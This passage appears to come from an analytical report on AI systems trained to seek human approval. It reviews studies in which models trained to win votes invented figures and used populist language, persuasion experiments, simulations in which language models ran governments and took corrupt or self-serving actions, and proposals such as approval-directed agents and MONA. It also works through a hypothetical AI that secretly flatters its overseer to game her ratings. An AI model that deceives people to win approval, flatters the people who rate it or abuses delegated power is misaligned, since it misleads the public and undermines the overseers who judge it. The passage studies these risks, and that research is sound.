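| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

An increase of 22.3% therefore means that about 70 speeches in 1,000 contained a new number, up from 57. The abstract also combines figures from different rows. The vote gain of 4.9 percentage points came from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% and 12.5% came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. In the row with the largest vote gain, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%.

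### Where the harm did not rise

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, for which GPT-4o-mini was given only each voter's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The models gained more votes from this audience, between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Populist language increased in all four cases, by 14 to 25%. Disinformation fell by 12% in one case and rose by 2 to 8% in the others, so it did not rise on average. The models could therefore win votes without inventing more numbers. El and Zou conclude that the populism result is robust, but the effect on disinformation depends more on how the audience is specified.

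The other tasks gave uneven results too. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales increased by less than 0.1 percentage points.

On social media, text feedback raised the share of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same method reduced Llama's share from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts became more popular. Both models ended near 5%, so the audience may have liked some numerical detail, whether or not the article supported it.

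### From simulated voters to real campaigns

The first audience of simulated voters included odd choices, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini played every voter, so its biases could influence every vote. Training may have found phrases that work better on GPT-4o-mini than on Americans.

To check the sales results with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from an untrained model and one from its trained version. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 out of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% share in the simulation. Gains with simulated shoppers can therefore carry over to real ones. But El and Zou ran no such test for speeches, and the participants never received the products. One trained model called a watch case silicone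 when the original description did not mention the material, and a real buyer might have returned the watch.

The disinformation detector can flag true statements and miss false ones. One biography in the study says the politician David Kustoff oversaw most of the corruption trials that sent a senator and 12 other defendants to prison. The detector could flag a speech for correctly putting the total at 13, but it would miss an invented endorsement from the police.

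El and Zou compared this detector with human labels on 20 examples. It flagged eight of the ten that people considered disinformation and none of the other ten. But ten examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector flagged only about 6% of speeches, so about half of those could be false alarms.

El and Zou treat populist language as a fault because it often oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people, but it is not necessarily false or harmful. In one of their examples, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions warned of the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Since both trained versions used the same words, the phrase may have come from the candidate's own biography. If so, training changed which parts of the biography the model emphasised, and a check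 for invented claims would not detect that.

Both models were small, and a more capable one might invent fewer details or hide them better. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini to write speeches, but OpenAI's system rejected the election data, although it allowed training for sales and social media. That safeguard would not stop a campaign that used a downloadable model. Each training run took only one or two hours on one graphics processor.

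The study has drawn little published criticism. One reader, commenting on the Language Log linguistics blog post *Moloch's bargain* (2025), mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6%. The complaint is fair, since each figure is an average of only three runs. There seems to be no direct replication yet. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a related result, in which language models competing in simulated bidding drifted towards deception without being told to deceive. But it also relied on a text-based simulation and used language models to audit the results.

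### How persuadable real people are

El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabricated information, which would weaken the incentive to invent it. Experiments with real people offer little support for this.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They report larger effects on candidate preference than video adverts typically have. Opposition voters moved 3 to 10 percentage points, according to the summary of *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a Scaling Laws podcast in which David Rand, one of the researchers, discussed the results. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues still found about a third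 of the effect more than a month later.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, which warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The models in El and Zou's study had similar instructions.

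*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes some models more persuasive than others. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive models gave the most information and did not need to tell the best stories or tailor arguments to each person. But they also gave the most misinformation. Models became less accurate when developers trained them to be more persuasive, according to the summary of Rand's interview. Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model pushed to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones.

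Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table compares the change in agreement with the change after a non-political chat.

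| Persuader | Number of people | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | – | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | – | about 12.9 |

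The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Still, no individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of similar length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

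The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Voters' reactions may therefore do little to keep a model from inventing numbers, at least until someone else has checked them.

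The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their political attitudes five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

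This decay makes timing important. Suppose one voter in ten has such a conversation, and each point of agreement adds a point of support at the polls. Conversations held the day before the vote would add about 1.3 points to a candidate's share, while those held ten months earlier would add about 0.2. Even the smaller figure could decide a very close race, but ordinary voters are harder to engage for 14 minutes than paid study participants.

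The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. In 2024 the large effects many had predicted did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is compatible with the experiments, because a model can be very persuasive in conversation and still change few votes if hardly anyone talks to it.

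### Winning an election and governing

The experiments gave AI the role of a candidate or campaigner, who can use only words to win votes. An incumbent also controls services, official information and the timing of benefits, and none of these experiments tested how an AI would use that control.

In El and Zou's elections, the candidate's biography was fixed and the model could change only the speech. It could not win votes by mending roads, so the results cannot show whether a system that could do so would still mislead people. In the imaginary city, the choice depended on whether another unit of messaging raised approval more than another unit of service. The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of how much effect messaging can have, but they did not compare it with the effect of services.

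Deception could also be harder to detect when a governing system controls official information. El and Zou's detector compares each speech with the prompt and treats the prompt as true. The system could publish a false crime figure and then quote it accurately in every speech, and the detector would find nothing wrong. To catch this, an auditor would need crime records that the system did not control.

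The simulated candidates had no rebates to hand out before the vote, and they did not face a second election in which voters could judge the winner's record.

If persuasion wears off, that would be less of a problem for an incumbent than for a campaign. A city's AI system could talk to residents whenever they reported a leak or applied for a parking permit, including on the day before the monthly survey. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The persuaders in their experiments were also unfamiliar to the participants, whereas residents would already know the city's system.

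A rival with an equally persuasive model could offset some of this advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides have access to the best models, the companies that build them can influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If residents and opposition parties relied on the city's AI system to write their messages, the incumbent would have that power too.

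## AI systems that make policy in experiments

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested an AI system that decided how much money people received. It could not communicate with them, unlike the language models that El and Zou trained to win votes, which could change only what they said. The 2022 study is probably the best evidence that training an AI system to win approval can produce a policy that serves people well.

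### A rule designed to win votes

The system acted as referee in an investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the referee divides it among the players. A game lasts ten rounds.

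Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and puts in 6. The others have 4 each, and one of them puts in all 4 while the other two put in nothing. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16. The table shows how many coins each player ends the round with, including those they kept, under three rules that correspond to well-known theories of fairness.

| How the referee divides the 16 coins | Had 10, gave 6 | Had 4, gave 4 | Had 4, gave nothing |
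|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (strict egalitarian) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| By number of coins given (libertarian) | 13.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| By share of own coins given (liberal egalitarian) | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal division doubles the money of the two players who gave nothing, and when people played under it, their contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages giving but preserves inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in this round ends up with exactly as much as if she had given nothing. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under that rule, but the richest did not give more.

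Training the referee on live games would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate human players, using data from more than 4,000 people in pilot studies. These virtual players voted for whichever rule had paid them more relative to the coins they started with, because this best predicted how people voted. By this measure, an extra coin matters five times as much to the vote of a player who starts with 2 coins as to the vote of one who starts with 10.

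The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a network to divide the fund. Its reward was the number of votes it won from virtual players against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. They tested the network on new people, added the data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. New players tried it and a competing rule, then voted between the two.

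| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | about 54% |
| Rule from an AI trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

(For the liberal egalitarian rule, the paper's text gives 54.5%, but its breakdown by starting amounts comes to 53.8%.)

The human referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The AI had practiced the game far more, though the referees had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment.

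The virtual voters did not always vote as real players did. In the most unequal games, where three players had 2 coins each, the AI's rule won 51.3% of the virtual vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, but 43.5% of the vote among real players.

### Why votes were a good guide in this game

Players played under both rules before choosing between them. After each round, a screen showed them what everyone had contributed and received. They could earn up to £8, and their votes affected the last four rounds. If three of the four players chose a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing those rounds under it, so nobody had a reason to vote tactically. The questionnaire answer that best predicted a player's vote was which rule they thought would be better for them individually.

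Voters therefore knew the results of each policy before they judged it, which removed the main cause of pandering. The game also had no hidden or long-delayed benefits like those of flood defences.

The AI had few ways to win votes dishonestly. In each round it chose only each player's share of the fund. It could not send messages, hide results or decide who voted. It had no memory of what a player had done in earlier rounds, and the researchers stopped training it before the final tests. The equivalent in the imaginary city would be a system whose messaging did not affect approval, so it could raise its score only through services.

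The lack of memory also made the rule easy to inspect. Koster and colleagues could plot how much the richest player would receive for any combination of contributions. A rule that depended on each player's history might have won more votes, but players and researchers would have found it harder to understand.

### Majorities, minorities and who gets a vote

The AI could still have won votes by taking money from one player and giving it to the other three. The version trained on purely self-interested virtual players did roughly this when starting amounts were unequal, paying mainly the three poorer players and neglecting the richest. Real people in the richest position soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. The majority therefore had a practical reason to treat the richest player reasonably well, because it needed her contributions.

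Many minorities have no such leverage. If the 16 coins came from an oil well instead of from contributions, a referee could give three players 5 coins each and the fourth player 1. That split would beat an equal one by three votes to one, and the fourth player could do nothing about it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but say it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the AI's objective. They also deny that their results support "AI government". They think the method can suggest policies, but people should choose the alternatives and decide what to adopt.

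The result of a vote also depends on who may vote and how the votes are counted. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines proposals for AI systems that follow the combined values of society. Designers of such a system must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to society's combined values, because those values are not defined until the decisions are made.

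The voters in the investment game were online workers in Britain and the United States, and each had one vote. The main analysis excluded games with missing data, so anyone who quit because they disliked a rule would not have counted against it.

Baum describes how designers could abuse each decision. They could count only their allies, ask loaded questions or combine the answers unfairly, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts to favour their own party. Suppose a city has five districts of 20 people, and 45 of its 100 residents approve of its AI system. If three districts have 11 supporters each and the other two have 6 each, the system has majority approval in three of the five districts, although 55 residents disapprove.

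Outsiders can also influence the result by hacking the system, spreading disinformation or keeping opponents from voting. If AI systems had votes, someone could gain more votes by making thousands of copies. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population. The AI then serves the killers because the victims' values no longer count, and without another ethical standard it would have no basis for judging the killings wrong.

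Baum uses "manipulation" to mean any action that changes society's combined values in the actor's favour, which includes teaching ethics and encouraging people to vote. Designers therefore need a standard from outside the vote for telling good influence from bad. One option is to have the AI mainly maximise people's well-being, and follow their combined values only where doing so would not greatly reduce well-being. But someone would then have to measure well-being, which is the difficulty that approval was meant to avoid.

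The paper is conceptual and deals mostly with people who try to influence an AI. But an AI rewarded for approval could use many of the same methods if it ran the voter roll.

### Training for returns or for endorsement

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), a follow-up to Democratic AI, Raphael Koster and others trained an AI to maximise players' total return instead of their votes. The AI gave out resources from a shared pool, and players could either return them with interest or keep them. It learned to be more generous when the pool was large and to give less, for a time, to people who kept too much. Players earned more, and the gains were shared more equally.

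The researchers then used what the AI had learned to write a similar rule that they could explain to players, and this version was more popular. A policy's popularity can depend on whether people understand it as well as on what it gives them. Being easy to understand can be a good reason to prefer a policy, since people can more easily challenge a rule they understand. But a system trained to win votes might reject a complicated rule that would have served people better.

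The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to write statements that a group will endorse. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted several statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose one with broad predicted support, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

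A system that writes statements can win endorsement by being vague, which the referee in the investment game could not do. Nearly everyone would endorse "the city should treat drivers and cyclists fairly", but that statement would not help the city decide whether to build a cycle lane. Tessler and colleagues found that the AI's statements were clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so vagueness does not seem to explain its success. However, people endorsed the statements without having to live under a policy based on them.

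### Language models that campaign and set taxes

Other researchers have given language models government roles in simulations, where the models follow written instructions and govern simulated people.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which workers choose how many hours to work and a planner sets income tax rates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that El and Zou trained, plays every role. The workers' skills and incomes are based on US census data, and each worker has a short biography, such as that of a teacher who supports higher taxes on the rich. The planner tries to maximise a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people on low incomes, and the tax revenue is shared equally among the workers. The model's instructions include a record of which tax rates have worked best so far, which takes the place of retraining.

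The planner did fairly well without elections. In one setting, its tax rates raised simulated welfare 93% above the level under current US federal rates. A search for better rates, starting from the planner's, raised it by 114%.

Karten and colleagues then let the workers elect one of themselves as planner each tax year. Candidates published their reasoning and a tax plan before the vote. In one sample platform, a candidate promises lower taxes on middle incomes because this would protect its own profits "while sounding fair to the median voter". The paper reports two runs with elections.

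The first had only three workers, and two of them kept electing each other. They kept their own utility (the simulation's measure of how well off a worker is) at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Unlike the richest player in the investment game, the third worker did not have enough leverage to make exploitation fail.

In the second run, 100 workers replaced their leader almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a new leader chose unusually good tax rates, and drifted when a poor policy won. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed tax system because they keep producing new ideas. They also say in their introduction that elections stabilise results in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with these swings. Because there was only one run of each kind, the experiment shows that both patterns can occur but not how often.

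### Constitutions for simulated politicians

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small political system with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played the politicians, citizens and media, while GPT-4o acted as mediator and judge. Each simulation lasted ten legislative sessions and included a budget crisis and a water shortage.

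The simulation compared different institutions. A minimal charter gave the politicians a few weakly enforced rules. A stronger charter told them to include minorities, explain trade-offs and put public welfare ahead of their own faction. In some versions an AI mediator also proposed compromises.

To measure self-serving behaviour, Srinivasan and Patapati created a power-preservation index, on which a higher score is worse. A program searches speeches, bills and media reports for eight kinds of language, including calls to suspend civil liberties or to change the rules to hinder opponents, and weights each instance by severity.

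| Institutions | Power-preservation index | Change in citizens' welfare | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Stronger charter, free debate | 0.92 | +0.05 | 6 |
| Stronger charter, AI mediator | 0.45 | +0.18 | 9 |

The index measures what the politicians say, so a legislator who proposes banning the minority party from a debate raises it even if the ban never happens. A politician who quietly abused power while talking about public welfare might score well. The stronger charter also specifies which values the models should express, so some of the improvement could be a change in vocabulary. However, welfare and the number of policies also rose, which suggests that more than vocabulary changed.

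The characters were also written to be difficult. According to one legislator's profile, power is "the only currency that matters", and he will call for temporary authoritarian measures under enough pressure. When he did so during the crises, he was following his instructions. The simulation can therefore test whether institutions restrain politicians who are inclined to abuse power, but not whether language models have that inclination.

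The paper reports averages over several runs, but the settings in its appendix specify one run for each set of institutions. It also illustrates the stronger charter with an excerpt from a run whose file name indicates the minimal one. These discrepancies raise further doubts about the large differences in the table, which need replication before anyone relies on them.

### Corruption in simulated governments

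*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026), a larger study, found that language models often broke the rules when they ran government institutions. The models were assigned roles such as the treasury, the central bank or parliament, each with its own objectives, powers and limits. The study compared six models under three forms of government labelled communist, socialist and US federal. These are simplified templates that differ in how they distribute and oversee power, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

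Another language model judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts, and its judgements agreed substantially with human ones on a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one clear case of core corruption, meaning a direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | US federal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
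| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt almost everywhere. Their table only partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 60% when the template changed, but under the communist template, replacing it with GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 10% to 75%. Each model also did worst under a different template. They also report that corruption increased with size among the Qwen models, but the largest did slightly better than the second largest.

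A single incident is enough to count a run as corrupt, so longer runs are more likely to be counted. If a judge wrongly flagged one segment in 100, a run of 100 segments would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The judge's real error rate was probably much lower, since Claude had no core corruption under one template. But most of the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs for each combination, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

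Removing the political labels did not change the general pattern for GPT-5 mini, so the word "communist" alone does not explain the results. Simple safeguards reduced corruption in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe cases. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend testing AI systems under realistic institutional rules before giving them authority, and having people oversee their most important actions.

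### Rulers who do not need approval

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests what happens when one language model has more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and the rest doubles, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool.

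In the equal version, all four players choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another version, a boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a king also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the last, the king first tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

Borah tested 11 models and gives detailed results for six of them, with five runs of each game. In the equal game, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 14 with a boss, 7 with a king, and 4 with a king who could lie. GPT-4o was the most restrained ruler. Its pool survived every run with a boss or an honest king, and three of the five in which the king could lie.

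A king that emptied the pool usually hurt itself too, so the collapses seem to reflect poor planning as well as greed. Suppose the other three players take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 from what it takes and 15 from what remains, and the pool refills. Twelve such rounds would earn it 240. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 and the game ends. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the pool collapsed after one round, and all four players together earned 42 on average, compared with 1,032 in the equal game.

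These kings did not need anyone's approval because the other players could not vote them out. The experiment did not test whether an election would have made them more careful. A king who could lie about the pool had some control over information, but three fewer surviving runs out of 30 is weak evidence that lying made survival less likely.

### Which systems sought approval, and what they could do to critics

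| Study | Where the AI's goal came from | Power over critics |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Training to win simulated votes | None. It could pay low contributors little, but could not see or affect anyone's vote |
| Tessler and colleagues | Training on people's judgements of statements | It could leave a view out of a statement, but members could object |
| Karten and colleagues | Instructions, with candidates competing for votes | It could tax an income group heavily, but not stop anyone from voting |
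| Srinivasan and Patapati | Instructions to play characters | Politicians could propose restrictions on opponents, and the index counted the proposals |
| Vedanta and Kumaraguru | Instructions to fill government roles | Roles had formal powers, but the main results do not separate punishing critics from other abuses |
| Borah | Instructions to play a resource game | A king could mislead the others, but they had no vote or public criticism to suppress |

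None of these experiments combined training for approval with the power to silence critics. The two systems trained for approval had little or no power to silence anyone, and the simulated politicians who threatened their opponents were playing characters written for them. Researchers could easily combine the two in the investment game by letting the referee send messages between rounds or choose which players vote. They could then test whether training for votes still led the referee to pay people fairly.

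## Proposals to make human approval an AI's goal

The referee in the investment game sought people's votes, but it could only divide coins, and its designers could switch it off. Some researchers have proposed human happiness or approval as a goal for systems that might be far more capable than the people judging them. Bill Hibbard wanted superintelligent machines to make people happy. Paul Christiano suggested that an AI should take whichever action a person would rate most highly. A team at Google DeepMind developed MONA, which rewards each step an AI takes according to how useful an overseer expects that step to be.

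### Machines that want people to be happy

In a 2001 article, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that intelligent machines need emotions, rather than laws, to guide them. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' software predicts share prices.

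Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might produce the signs of happiness without any happy people, for example by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. His *Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a story that may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

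The same examples can fit many concepts. An image made of three black or white pixels can take eight forms, and there are 256 ways to sort those eight into "smile" and "not a smile". If a teacher labels five of them, eight of the 256 ways still agree with every label, and the examples don't show which one the teacher meant. A machine trained on photographs of people would never have seen a microscopic smiley face, so its training might not determine how to classify one.

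People might also notice the mistake too late. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Yudkowsky (2006) argues in the email thread *Two draft papers* that once the machine can manufacture smiling faces, it would make so many that people's frowns would count for little.

Hibbard (2006) replied in the same thread that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that no person would be fooled by a smiley face. He also said that Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated plan. In Hibbard's 2004 design, the machine keeps learning what counts as happiness and is rewarded when people agree that it has learned this correctly. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls the smiley-face scenario contradictory, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human face.

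Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designers would like. The machine could detect every difference between a person and a smiley face and still count both as smiles. He thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, since the machine might count tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as people who agreed with it. In his last reply, Hibbard argued that people broadly agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people.

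By the end of their debate, Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could distinguish people's idea of happiness from a simpler one, but disagreed about which its rewards would train it to pursue. Hibbard is probably right that a very capable system could predict whom people would call happy. But that would help only if training made the system pursue people's idea of happiness rather than a simpler idea that had earned the same rewards. Neither man could show which result training would produce, because Hibbard deliberately left the learning algorithm open and Yudkowsky's main illustration was a doubtful story about a primitive neural network.

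### Happiness that people would reject

A machine could also understand happiness perfectly and still make people happy in a way they would refuse if asked. In 2003 Yudkowsky warned that giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy the goal of Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2003) replied in the email *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind would come to associate happiness with things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

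Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, pressed the point in 2006, asking why the machine wouldn't find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard said it should aim for long-term life satisfaction, and that most people would not recognise this in someone whose pleasure centres were always on. Powell replied that he would not do this himself because he cared what people said they wanted, whereas the machine would care only about their happiness. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

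That answer makes approval part of the plan again, but it doesn't settle whose approval counts. Someone might refuse the drug today and praise it every day after taking it. Bob the conspiracy theorist raises the same problem, and recognizing happiness better would not solve it.

Hibbard also listed conditions that a fair critic should assume, some of which would prevent other kinds of cheating. One is that the machine should count people who die as maximally unhappy. For example, suppose nine people have a happiness of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, and a tenth has −6. Their average is 4.8. If the tenth person died and dropped out of the calculation, the average would rise to 6. Under Hibbard's rule it would fall to 4.4, so the machine would gain nothing by killing her. A city would need a similar rule for unhappy residents who moved away.

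### Approval-directed agents

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur acts on predictions, Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so one person could oversee many agents.

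An approval-directed system doesn't count future approval as a benefit of its current action, which removes one reason to manipulate its overseer. Suppose a city's AI can either improve a bus route, which its overseer would rate 0.7 out of 1, or start secretly flattering her, which she would rate 0.1 if she knew about it. The flattery would make her rate each of the next nine actions 1. Ten honest actions rated 0.7 each would total 7 points, while flattery would lead to a total of 9.1, so a system that maximises its total rating would flatter her. An approval-directed system compares only 0.7 with 0.1, so it improves the bus route.

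Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably work carelessly too, but won't pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes. If Hugh wants to turn Arthur off, shutting down will usually be the highest-rated action, even if Arthur thinks he could be more useful by staying on.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes that Hugh, the overseer, needs to know everything that Arthur, the AI, knows, but nothing more. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence. But if Arthur knows something that Hugh would never learn, Arthur has no reason to act on it.

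Hugh can try to catch up by questioning the AI, but current language models are not always reliable when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11% of cases. An overseer who doubts a sound recommendation might therefore talk the AI out of it.

The rating scale can also encourage dangerous risks. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the right choice and 0 to the wrong one, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 to a collapse and 0.9 to needless waiting, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur waits. A government rated only on whether each decision turned out to be right might similarly take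 small risks of disaster.

Persuasion is a more serious difficulty. Developers would probably have to train Arthur on real ratings, and Christiano acknowledges that this would favour actions whose descriptions alone distort the overseer's judgement. Some researchers consider this a fatal flaw. Approval-direction gives Arthur no reason to prepare Hugh for future decisions, but he could still choose an action because it comes with a brilliant, misleading explanation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI was more persuasive than even coached debaters, so a human overseer would need more than confidence in her own judgement to resist it.

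The overseer also limits how well the system can perform. An approval-directed chess player chooses moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests giving Hugh more time, assistants and computing power, and using each generation of AI to help him oversee the next. That would make Hugh better informed but also more dependent on what AI systems told him.

Another unsolved problem, which Christiano considers probably the most important, is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without it developing goals internally. In a comment on Arbital, he also says that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about robustness, apparently because of how a system that predicts people would generalise. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. Arthur may predict Hugh's ratings well in familiar cases but badly in strange ones.

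### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, while the overseer considers the future on its behalf. Each step of training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing its results.
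3. The agent receives this estimate, plus any immediate reward.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to that reward alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's first action should maximise the expected total reward over all steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. With MONA, it should maximise r₁ᴵ + r₁ᴬ, where r₁ᴵ is the immediate reward and r₁ᴬ is the overseer's estimate. MONA ignores everything that happens after the action, while path-specific objectives ignore only the gains that come through a chosen variable.

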